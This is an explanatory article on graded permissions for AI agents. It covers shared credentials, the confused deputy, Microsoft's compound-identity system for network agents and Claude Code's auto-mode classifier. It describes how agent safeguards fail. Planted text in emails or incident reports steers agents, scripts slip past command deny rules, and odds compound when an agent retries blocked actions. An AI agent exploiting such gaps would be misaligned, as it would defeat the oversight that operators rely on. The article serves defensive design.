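# Tiered Permissions for AI Agents and What Shared Credentials Do to Them

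## What graded permissions are and why they depend on identity

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, such as a command shell, a database or another company's web service. A language model picks each step, and a surrounding program, the harness, runs the tool call and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand, so an organisation that deploys an agent has to decide what it may do on its own. Organisations usually sort the agent's actions into grades, or tiers, allowing some freely, some only after a person approves, and some not at all. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank what AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, behind a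 national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents.

A bookkeeper at a small firm might ask an agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and email reminders to the customers. The accounting system that holds the invoices is the resource, meaning the system the agent acts on. To get in, the agent presents a credential, which is a secret or signed token that the accounting system accepts as proof. The system checks that the credential is genuine and works out whose it is, which is authentication. It then looks up whether that party, called the principal, may read invoices, which is authorisation. The principal could be the bookkeeper, the agent, or a catch-all account that the firm set up for "integrations" years ago, depending on which credential somebody gave the agent.

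*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is "thus the unit of accountability". If several agents share a principal, they have the same rights, and the record lists all their actions under the same name.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that authenticating an agent does not establish that it may take a particular action for a particular person. The model's choice to call a tool does not count as permission either. In the paper's account, the model proposes the call, and the system around it must still decide whether to allow it.

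### The ladder of tiers

A typical scheme has four permission levels. At "read", the agent may look at invoices but not change anything. At "propose", it may draft a reminder or a payment order, which a person then sends. At "write after approval", the agent makes the change itself once someone has confirmed that specific operation. "Never" covers prohibited actions, such as deleting the ledger.

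The middle tiers look alike to the person clicking the button, but they require different credentials. An agent that only proposes changes needs no write permission, because the person makes the change under their own credential. An agent that writes after approval needs a credential that allows writing even before approval is given. Something other than the credential therefore has to enforce the pause for approval, and if that fails, the credential won't prevent the change.

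Even the lowest tier, "read", grants more than its name suggests if it comes with an open internet connection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that may read certain records and could process them either locally or through a hosted service. Using the hosted service sends the records to another company, and permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

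*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) suggests sorting actions into tiers, so that automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, novel, high in impact or visible outside the organisation. If people had to review every action, they would tire, and the repeated requests would wear down their scrutiny until they approved by reflex.

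All such sorting rests on the principle of least privilege, which says that a principal should get only the permissions its task needs. A programmer can list the permissions ordinary software needs by reading its code. Zhou and Zhang stress that an agent may reach the same goal by several routes that need different permissions. It may also discover halfway through that it needs a file nobody thought of, so any list of the permissions it needs is partly a guess about how it will do the task.

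### Where a limit can take effect

A rule such as "never delete an invoice" can be set in the agent's instructions, in the harness, or in the resource together with the credential it accepts.

The easiest place to put a rule is in the model's instructions. Instructions can express wishes that no permission system has a setting for, such as leaving alone a customer who is disputing a bill. A capable model will mostly comply, but when it doesn't, nothing blocks the action, so a forbidden deletion goes ahead. Models lose track of things over long tasks, and they are open to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in an email or web page and the model takes it for an instruction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and lists reliance on the agent's best efforts under "no known enforcement mechanism". That seems right, because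 an instruction makes the model less likely to attempt an action but doesn't stop the attempt from succeeding.

The harness can do more because it can check each tool call before running it. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Claude Code checks its "deny", "ask" and "allow" rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission. According to Anthropic, denying a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while denying one pattern of command leaves the tool in place and blocks the matching calls. The harness can also wait for an answer before running a call, which makes it the natural place to enforce "write after approval".

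It may not cover every path to a user's files. The University of Vermont, in guidance on the same product, describes two paths. One is the built-in tools for reading and editing, and the other is the command shell and any programs it starts, such as Python or git. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. For instance, a rule that blocks the standard delete command does not match a short script that deletes the same file by other means. Lower-level confinement helps because an operating system can restrict the whole process. Zhou and Zhang note that systems which intercept browser requests or confine tool servers cover paths that checks on individual tool calls may miss.

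It also matters who controls the permission check. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that a check inside the agent's own process fails when the process fails, and that the same team changes both, in the same release and under the same pressure. Both work for a company that builds a separate control layer, and their paper offers design reasoning but no measured results. The structural point still holds, because a harness restricts only the agent that runs inside it, and a second program with the same password can bypass it.

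The remaining place to enforce a permission is the resource itself. If the agent's account has no permission to delete invoices, the accounting system rejects the request, whether the model misread its instructions, an attacker planted text, or a script bypassed the harness. Rules about what an agent must never do are therefore best enforced at the resource.

But the resource has little information about a request. It rarely has the request's purpose, so it allows a permitted action even when the reason for it is bad. The permissions it offers are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a token that permits sending email but doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Oswal and Cadeddu make the same criticism of gateways, which can open or close the route to a payments service but can't determine which payments an agent may make. A resource also normally allows or refuses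 a request immediately, with no way to ask the bookkeeper first, and it bases that decision on the principal named in the credential. The harness has good information about which agent is running but limited power to stop it, whereas the resource can stop the agent but has only the information about it that the credential carries.

### An access decision as a function

An access decision can be written as a function D(p, a, c) that returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". Here p is the principal, a is the action (including its target, such as one invoice), and c is any other relevant context, such as the time, the session and the network address. Surapani and colleagues use a longer form that replaces p with the whole chain of principals and has separate entries for the call's arguments, the delegated scope and the evidence of where the request came from. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South,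 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, expresses the same decision as a question: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time?

The resource has no direct access to an agent x, so it derives a principal, id(x), from the agent's credential and computes D(id(x), a, c). If agents x and y use the same credential, then id(x) = id(y), and D must return the same answer for both whenever the action and context are the same. A firm that wants x to read and y to write cannot enforce that difference at the resource, however carefully it writes the policy, because the resource maps both agents to the same principal.

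Identity collapse occurs when a resource identifies several agents, or an agent and a person, as the same principal and therefore cannot apply different limits to them.

Context can partly solve this problem. If x always connects from one machine and y from another, a policy can tell them apart by address. The address then serves as an identity, but a poor one, since everything else on that machine shares it. The firm can also keep separate rules for x and y in their harnesses, but those rules work only to the extent that the harnesses enforce them.

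### Three agents on one account

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm now uses three agents in the accounting system. A reporting agent needs 4 permissions, a reminder agent needs 6, and a payments agent needs 10. All three need the same two permissions, say reading the customer list and reading invoices, and no other permission is shared. To save trouble, the firm gives all three agents the password to a single service account, which is an account for software rather than a person.

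For all three agents to work, the account must have every permission that any of them needs. That means the 2 common permissions, plus 2 more for reporting, 4 for reminders and 8 for payments, for a total of 16. Since each agent logs in as the account, each agent holds all 16.

| Agent | Needs | Holds | Holds without needing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Reminders | 6 | 16 | 10 |
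| Payments | 10 | 16 | 6 |

The reporting agent has the most modest job but the largest share of permissions it doesn't need. Three quarters of its permissions have nothing to do with reporting, including 8 that exist only so that the payments agent can pay people. If the firm's policy puts payments under "never" for the reporting agent, the resource doesn't enforce that restriction, because the shared account's tier for each operation is the most permissive tier that any of its users requires.

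Agents on a shared account can also gain excess permissions when their own work hasn't changed. Suppose the firm adds a fourth agent that needs 5 permissions, 3 of them new to the account. The account then has 19 permissions, and the other three agents each gain 3 they don't need. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance for the company's cloud customers, warns of a slower buildup, in which staff widen an agent's permissions whenever it gets an "access denied" error and no single review catches the drift. If agents share an account, each permission added this way goes to all of them.

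An unused permission does no harm while the agents work as intended and the password stays secret. If either condition fails, the permission determines how much damage is possible. An instruction planted in a customer's email can now make the reminder agent move money. AWS adds that if a shared key leaks, every agent that holds it stays exposed until the key has been replaced for all of them.

Besides giving agents excess permission, a shared credential hides which agent acted, because the resource's log records only the principal and the agents all share one. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), 20 agents use one database password, and the database log shows the credential but not which agent used it. Suppose an invoice disappears at the bookkeeper's firm. Any of the three agents could have deleted it, even though only the payments agent should be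 deleting invoices, and the log doesn't show which one did. Investigators can try to match the log's times against the harnesses' own records, if those exist and the clocks agree.

Sharing an account also makes it harder to revoke one agent's access. If the reminder agent starts behaving oddly and the firm wants it off the accounting system, the system can only disable the shared account, which also stops reporting and payments. The firm could instead change the password and give the new one to the other two agents, but that takes time and interrupts their work. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a switch that their system checks on every request, so that cutting off an agent takes effect at its next action. They observe that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch, and operators would presumably also hesitate to use one that stops payments. To switch off only one agent, the system needs a separate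 identity for each.

Many organisations run agents on shared keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6%.

### How an identity disappears

A shared service account is the simplest form of identity collapse, but there are others. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, use "principal attribution failure" to describe cases where an organisation has found the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable person or body. They treat working out which agent caused an outcome as a separate problem. They say principal attribution can fail when agents act through an account that several principals share or that belongs to no principal, when an agent serves many users but the records omit whose task it was doing, or when the organisation's identity systems fail to link agents to the people answerable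 for them.

They mostly address how to reconstruct events afterwards. The same gaps also do damage earlier, when a decision is being made, and there it helps to distinguish four forms of gap.

With a shared service account, the resource has neither the agent's name nor the user's.

If the bookkeeper lets the agent use the bookkeeper's own account, the resource identifies the agent as the bookkeeper. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every downstream log then shows the agent's actions as the person's. The union argument applies here too, because the agent needs 6 permissions and gets everything the bookkeeper has. AWS also warns that an agent that assumes a user's role in its cloud receives the user's full permissions for the whole session. A borrowed human login may be more dangerous than the service account, because the record looks complete and gives a reader no reason to suspect that an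 agent was involved.

When an agent serves many users, its own credential can let a resource distinguish it from every other agent without identifying the person who made the request. If the firm puts its reporting agent in a staff chat channel, the accounting system can't distinguish the owner's requests from a trainee's.

The user's identity can also be lost when agents delegate work to each other. The bookkeeper asks one agent to do a job, and that agent passes part of it to another, which calls the accounting system. Surapani and colleagues describe how context is lost at each step. The first agent summarises the task, the next gets only a partial description, and the final call carries a credential that identifies the running software and not the user. The request is properly authenticated, but it is no longer connected to anything the bookkeeper approved.

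Reid and colleagues hold that mature standards already provide the technology to close these gaps within a single organisation. South also thinks existing standards work well for agents inside one organisation, but warns that they may fall short when an agent has to apply several people's permissions at once, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a whole team. The two views largely fit together. Recording who asked for each task requires better logs, which existing tools can handle. Getting the resource to treat the owner's request and the trainee's request differently is harder, because both names have to reach the resource in a form it can check.

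### Delegation, impersonation and the confused deputy

The OAuth family of standards lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. One of these standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways for a party A to act for a party B. In impersonation, the recipient cannot distinguish A from B. In delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the recipient has a record that A is acting for B.

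A token can let an agent impersonate the bookkeeper with limited permissions, such as only reading invoices and only for ten minutes. This keeps the agent from having more access than it needs, but the log still records that the bookkeeper read the invoices, and the accounting system still cannot apply a rule about agents.

Delegation keeps both names, and a failure that predates AI agents by decades and involved no shared password shows most clearly why a resource needs both. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, was in a system directory. Staff wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file there, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could give the compiler the name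 of a file for debugging output. When one user gave it the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Every check in that story worked as designed. The user had no right to touch the billing file, and the compiler did. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. A program with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. Hardy's preferred cure was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that a user could only give the compiler files the user could already write. Hardy's employer sold a system built on capabilities,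 which may partly explain this preference, but the diagnosis does not depend on capabilities being the right cure.

Agents fit the pattern closely. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an authenticated user who asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user is not permitted to read the personnel database, but the agent is, so the database's rules allow the query if the agent runs it. The deputy can also be an agent acting for another agent. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a request.

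If both names reach the resource, it can allow the action only when D(user, a, c) and D(agent, a, c) are both "allow". The salary query then fails. A shared credential gives every agent the union of everybody's permissions, whereas this check gives an agent only the permissions that both it and the person it is working for have.

The double check can fail against prompt injection. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text telling the reminder agent to forward the full list of debtors to an outside address. The bookkeeper is allowed to send that list and so is the agent, and both are correctly identified, so both checks pass. Surapani and colleagues treat this as another confused deputy problem, in which text from an untrusted source gets to use the user's authority. They want the decision to depend also on where the request originated, but an accounting system or a mail server has no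 record of that unless the harness supplies one.

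## Microsoft's network agents: layered checks and read access to production

A network team at Microsoft has built the double check on user and agent into a production system. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes the access rules for more than 20 AI agents that help run the company's cloud network. The network spans hundreds of datacentres, and one badly configured device can cause a regional outage. The agents need to see a great deal to investigate faults. But an agent that misreads a fault, or mistakes planted text in an incident report for an instruction, should not be able to reconfigure a router.

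Malik and colleagues reject the two usual approaches to agent permissions. They think that confining agents to a read-only sandbox wastes much of their value, and that giving them the same privileges as the engineers they serve is too risky. Their own system falls between the two but is much closer to the sandbox.

### Four kinds of actor

The system distinguishes four kinds of actor, and the type of actor largely settles who may change the network.

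| Actor | Identity it presents | Write access | Why the team trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Personal login with a second factor | Full, with temporary elevation | Login checks and training |
| AI agent | The user's token plus the agent's own identity | None to core production systems | The user delegated the task |
| Service | Its own managed identity | Limited | Code review |
| Playbook | A system managed identity | Limited | Engineers wrote and tested it in advance |

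A managed identity is an account that Microsoft's cloud issues to software so that nobody has to store a password for it. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps, such as draining the traffic from a device, restarting it and checking its health. Engineers review, test and approve each playbook before deploying it. An agent that finds a fault cannot repair it, so it hands the job to a suitable playbook, which makes the change under its own identity.

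The case for this arrangement is that playbooks are deterministic, so a reviewer who reads one knows what it will do each time it runs on the same inputs. A language model may act differently on identical inputs because of random sampling, a change in its context or a model update, so its past good behavior is only weak evidence of how it will act later.

That argument covers the steps inside the playbook but not the decision to run it. A flawless restart procedure will still cause an outage if an agent runs it on a healthy router that is carrying all the traffic. The playbook also has write permission that the agent lacks, so it could become what Hardy calls a confused deputy. The limits on when and where a playbook may run therefore matter as much as the code review. The system checks a playbook's scope, the incident it belongs to and a time window. Teams can also require an agent to pause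 for human review at set points, although Malik and colleagues do not say whether starting a playbook can be one of them.

A companion paper from June 2026, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), makes the boundary look less strict. It describes an execution agent that obtains device locks and authorisation tokens and then applies repairs, resolving more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person. The two accounts are consistent if the execution agent makes all its changes through playbooks. But in Malik's design, the system derives playbooks by watching engineers and continually revises them based on the results of the agents' own runs. At the highest of five levels of autonomy, an agent can refine its own procedures. Because these playbooks are fixed only between revisions, they should have write permission only if somebody reviews each new version.

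### Two names on one request

Each agent request carries what Malik and colleagues call a compound identity, which combines an on-behalf-of token from the engineer who started the work, the agent's own managed identity, and a record of the context, such as the incident that triggered the task. The system grants only the permissions that the engineer and the agent both have and that the context allows.

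Suppose there are three possible actions (viewing a device's status, reading its configuration and changing its configuration) in each of three datacentres, making nine possible permissions. The engineer on call may take all three actions in datacentres 1 and 2. The agent may view status and read configurations in all three datacentres. The incident is in datacentre 1, so the context allows any action there and none elsewhere.

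| Set | Contents | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (U) | View, read and change in datacentres 1 and 2 | 6 |
| Agent (A) | View and read in datacentres 1, 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Context (C) | View, read and change in datacentre 1 | 3 |
| Compound identity (U ∩ A ∩ C) | View and read in datacentre 1 | 2 |
| One shared account (U ∪ A) | View and read everywhere, change in 1 and 2 | 8 |

With a shared account, the agent would have eight of the nine permissions and could reconfigure devices in two datacentres. With the compound identity, it has only two permissions. If the engineer later gains the right to change configurations in datacentre 3, the intersection stays the same because A contains no permissions to change configurations.

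The idea of limiting a program to what both it and its user may do predates AI agents. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, guidance for developers of ordinary applications, defines effective permission this way. The network team's rule adds the context. It covers one step, from a user to an agent, and chains of several agents raise additional problems.

The system needs more than the token to compute the intersection. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, every token from Entra, the company's identity service, has exactly one subject. When an agent works on behalf of a user, that subject is the user, so administrators can attach access policies only to the user. The token still identifies the agent in a separate field for the requesting party, and Microsoft advises that resources read such fields when they authorise calls and write logs. In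 the network system, a central authorisation engine does this for more than 30 tools.

### One request through five layers

Suppose a router in datacentre 1 starts dropping packets and the engineer asks a diagnostic agent to find out why. The agent requests the router's details from TopologyService, which holds the map of the network. The engine first confirms that the engineer's token is fresh and that the agent's managed identity is valid. The request must then pass five layers, any of which can reject it.

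1. **Platform.** The engine checks that the requester belongs to the security group for the whole platform.
2. **Tool.** It checks whether this role may use TopologyService. The same agent might have no access to DeviceProxy, a separate service for reaching the devices.
3. **Function.** The role includes the function that looks up a device and leaves out the one that updates a configuration, so the agent can examine the router but not alter it.
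4. **Parameter.** The engine compares the values in the call with the policy. One sample policy accepts only datacentre names that begin with "dc1-", "dc2-" or "dc3-", so a question about a fourth datacentre fails although the tool and the function are both allowed.
5. **Execution context.** A rule might admit the call only during an active incident, and for no more than ten devices.

The parameter layer limits the values an agent can pass to a function, which an ordinary role cannot do. A role that permits "query devices" allows queries about one router or every router. Malik and colleagues point out that an agent with unrestricted parameters for that function could map the entire network. In their data, the parameter layer consistently accounted for most refusals.

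Parameter rules match text, though, and text only loosely reflects what a policy's author meant. Another sample policy lets a role update configurations unless the environment's name contains "prod-". An environment named "production-east" would not match that pattern, so the update would go ahead. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot express every limit of this kind. Listing the permitted names is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because the rule then rejects any name that nobody foresaw.

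The harness removes some requests before they reach the engine. Each agent has a declared list of tools, and the model never sees the others. Agents still regularly tried to call tools outside their list because the model had hallucinated abilities. Malik and colleagues conclude that it is essential to refuse anything the policy does not mention.

Each tool's own team writes the policy for it in a file and changes that file through code review. A change takes effect within 30 seconds of approval. A central team managed all the policies for the first three months. After the tool teams took over, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The people who run a tool probably know best which of its functions are dangerous, but they may know less about security, which Malik and colleagues list as a weakness. Platform-wide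 rules that no team can override only partly offset it.

An engine in front of the tools protects them only if no request can bypass it. The team bars agents and workflow engines from connecting to devices directly, and lets people do so only in an emergency. Microsoft goes further in its general advice on agent permissions, which says every downstream service should check the role and scope again on each call, because otherwise any service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point.

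### Elevation for hours, approval for one operation

Suppose the agent uses its read access, which has no expiry date, to find a faulty configuration on the router. Changing the configuration requires the next tier, where an actor receives a stronger role for at most eight hours. The team chose this limit, as Microsoft lets administrators set the maximum for such roles anywhere from one to 24 hours. An agent can reach this tier only through a playbook. Some production writes need the highest tier, in which several people approve a single operation, and an agent cannot start that process. If no playbook fits, the agent can recommend a repair, but a person has to do the rest.

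Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* explains that the human staff who run its online services also have no standing privileged access to production. They request a role for a particular job, a reviewer approves it, and it expires after a set time. The agents differ in that they cannot request the role themselves.

The upper tiers differ in what people approve. Under elevation, they approve a period in which the holder may make any number of changes that the role allows, and they cannot know beforehand what those changes will be. Multi-party approval covers a single operation, which the approvers can inspect. Approving one operation at a time seems better suited to an unpredictable actor, so it is a little odd that the team bars agents from multi-party approval entirely. Malik and colleagues argue that a non-deterministic actor should never authorise its own high-risk operations,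 however good its record. But an agent that submitted a request would not be authorising it, because other people would still have to agree. A stronger reason for the ban may be that an agent can submit requests without tiring, while the people who review them cannot stay attentive.

The companion paper gives more weight to an agent's track record. In it, Malik promotes an agent to a higher level of autonomy once its success rate, rollbacks and human overrides have stayed within set thresholds for long enough, and demotes it automatically if failures rise. The two papers differ on whether good behaviour should earn an agent more authority, though they could be compatible if promotion applied only to low-risk work.

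Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that helps customers keep their own cloud services running, has different limits. It has read-only access by default, but Microsoft also offers a "Privileged" level, at which the agent itself carries out approved actions such as restarting containers. If a read-only agent needs to restart a service, it asks an administrator to authorise the step with the administrator's own credentials, then returns to its own identity. This on-behalf-of access gives the agent a permission it lacks, whereas an agent on Microsoft's network can do only what both the user's token and its own limits allow.

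### Eight months of figures

Malik and colleagues report on eight months in production, with 123 human users and more than 60 playbooks. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked all of them. The team counted no unauthorised writes. The engine wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Its checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds.

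The delay is the easiest result to accept, because a language model often takes seconds to choose its next step and a few milliseconds of checking would go unnoticed. Speed is therefore no reason to leave an agent's calls unchecked.

The zero deserves more suspicion because the people who built the system reported it, and their evidence comes from the same engine that blocks requests. If a bad policy let a write through, the engine would presumably log it as authorised, and a write that bypassed the engine would not appear in its log at all. An independent reviewer would start from the changes on the devices and look for an approval for each one.

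Zhou and Zhang propose a stricter test for access control, in which an evaluator separately measures blocked attempts, successful violations and wrongful refusals of permitted work, as well as which unauthorised effects remain possible. An agent can have an excessive permission without using it in ordinary runs, so months without an incident do not prove that the permission is absent. Malik and colleagues report figures for blocked attempts, violations and wrongful refusals, but no deliberate effort to break the system and no measure of what an agent could still have done.

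The sample of 47 attempts is also small. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability that all 47 would fail is (1 − p)^47, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 6%. Even with perfect detection, the record is compatible with a system that lets through roughly one attempt in 16. This calculation is generous to the system because it assumes random failures. A fixed rule stops every attempt of the kind its author foresaw and may miss every attempt of another kind, so the result depends on which kinds occurred in those eight months.

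The larger difficulty is that agents had no way to write to the core systems. The team's access matrix denies them writes to the central platform and to devices through the proxy, and it forbids direct connections. The lack of unauthorised writes to these systems shows that a flat prohibition held. That result is useful but is weak evidence about graded write access, because the system did not grant any.

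The same matrix also allows agents to write to telemetry systems and to corporate and development tools, subject to each tool's rules, even though Malik and colleagues classify agents as read-only in their list of actors. Graded write access was in force on those tools, but they do not report how many writes, refusals and mistakes occurred there, which would have been the most informative result in the paper.

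Playbooks, which can change production, ran 1,474 times in the measurement period. If an agent chose the wrong playbook, or the right one for the wrong device, the change would still have been an authorised write. The count of zero unauthorised writes therefore excludes the kind of error that this design makes most likely.

The volume of work is also uncertain. Malik and colleagues' abstract reports thousands of operations a day, but their table of metrics gives 450 a day across all the agents. The larger figure includes playbooks, which may account for the difference. But if the 1,474 runs were spread over the whole eight months, there were about six a day, and each would have needed some 250 operations to bring the daily total to even 2,000. At 450 operations a day, an error rate of 0.3% would mean one or two wrongful refusals a day, or some 330 over eight months, which is about seven for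 every escalation attempt the system caught.

Refusals became rarer over the period, which Malik and colleagues attribute to agents learning their limits "through reinforcement", but they describe no training that would have had that effect. Policy changes were also getting faster, and widening a rule also reduces refusals. Some of the decline they see as progress may therefore come from looser limits, which would be a bad sign.

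### Night work, and agents that feed other agents

The compound identity needs an engineer with an active session, which Malik and colleagues list as a problem for incidents outside working hours. When no user is signed in, Microsoft's identity service can issue the token to the agent alone. The user then drops out of the formula, and effective access becomes A ∩ C. In the earlier example, the engineer has no rights in datacentre 3, so an agent acting under the engineer's name would have no access during an incident there. Under its own name, the agent could do both kinds of reading.

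An agent that works unattended therefore needs narrower permissions than the same agent working for somebody, and a named owner who is accountable for it. If an engineer's session were left open overnight as a shortcut, the log would record the agent's actions as the engineer's, even though the engineer was asleep, and the agent would be using the engineer's permissions for work the engineer had not requested.

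Rules for each agent also fail to cover what one agent passes to another. Suppose an agent that summarises incidents reads a description in which somebody has planted a false claim that a router is faulty, and repeats the claim in its summary. A second agent, which is allowed to start playbooks, reads the summary and starts one that restarts the router. Both agents stayed within their permissions, the engineer was entitled to ask for each step, and the playbook did what its reviewers had approved. Malik and colleagues concede that their policies do not fully cover such cases.

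## Claude Code: permission prompts and the classifier that replaced them

Microsoft could bar its network agents from changing core production systems because engineers had already written playbooks that make the changes. A coding agent can't be restricted that way, since its job is to edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the developer before most of these actions. During 2026, Anthropic moved most of that checking to a second language model and published data on why.

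### Permission modes and rules

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code may take without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the user documentation, lists six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Code that the developer will review afterwards |
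| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that pass a check | Working out a change before making it |
| Auto | Everything that passes the background checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the rules already approve | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated containers |

Manual mode corresponds roughly to the tier "write after approval", and plan mode to "propose". A developer can switch between most modes with a key press, so the tier is a property of the session and can change halfway through a task.

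Users and administrators can add "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules on top of the mode, and a deny rule always overrides the other two. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud also blocks the command that lists stored files, even if another rule allows it by name. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass.

Allow rules cannot approve a standard delete command that Claude Code recognises as aimed at the root of the file system or the user's home directory. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal shows a prompt, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check covers only two delete commands, and Anthropic warns that other approved commands can delete the same directories. Anthropic has added a setting, with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" in its name, that removes this prompt in bypass mode.

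### What users did with the prompts

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people stopped reading. If 97 of 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a careful reviewer will approve those 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with danger.

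Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of those rules amount to approving any command. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python. The effect is much the same, because a Python script can start other programs and delete whatever the developer can delete. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of all active users who have in effect approved everything in advance is 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second. Either way, the approval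 tier had stopped working for many people before Anthropic replaced it.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order.

1. It applies the user's rules, but suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as any Python command. A narrow rule that allows one test command stays in force.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit them in the working directory. Writes to protected places, such as the agent's own settings and the folder that holds the code's history, need a further check. So does the first read outside the working directory, which prompts the user.
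3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. On a small test set, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

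The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious passages. The classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions when Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results.

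Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it, and it may be unable to determine whose job it is.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and overwriting a shared code history with a "force push". A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation but has to name what makes the action dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch can lift the block, normally for one action. The classifier also follows prohibitions, so "don't push" makes it block pushes it would otherwise allow. It rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so they are lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that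 set them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

The classifier should never approve actions under a "hard deny", whatever the user says. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

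These limits matter because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous command. Suppose it misses 11% of them, as it did in a study Anthropic published in August, and that its misses are independent across variants of a command. The chance that at least one variant gets through is then 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, for three variants and about 90% for twenty. Misses on variants of the same command are hardly independent, so the real figures are probably lower, but stopping after three blocks still removes a lot of risk.

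In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the November documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which looks like a step backwards for safety.

### From optional preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API access to follow within days. Manual was still the default everywhere. In August Anthropic began switching the defaults and aimed to include the remaining customers within about a month. The switch took longer than planned, and Enterprise sessions still started in Manual in late September.

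| Plan or type of use | From 14 August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise and API accounts | Manual, with auto optional | Auto |
| Access through other cloud providers | Manual, with auto optional | Auto |
| Unattended scripts | Manual | Manual |

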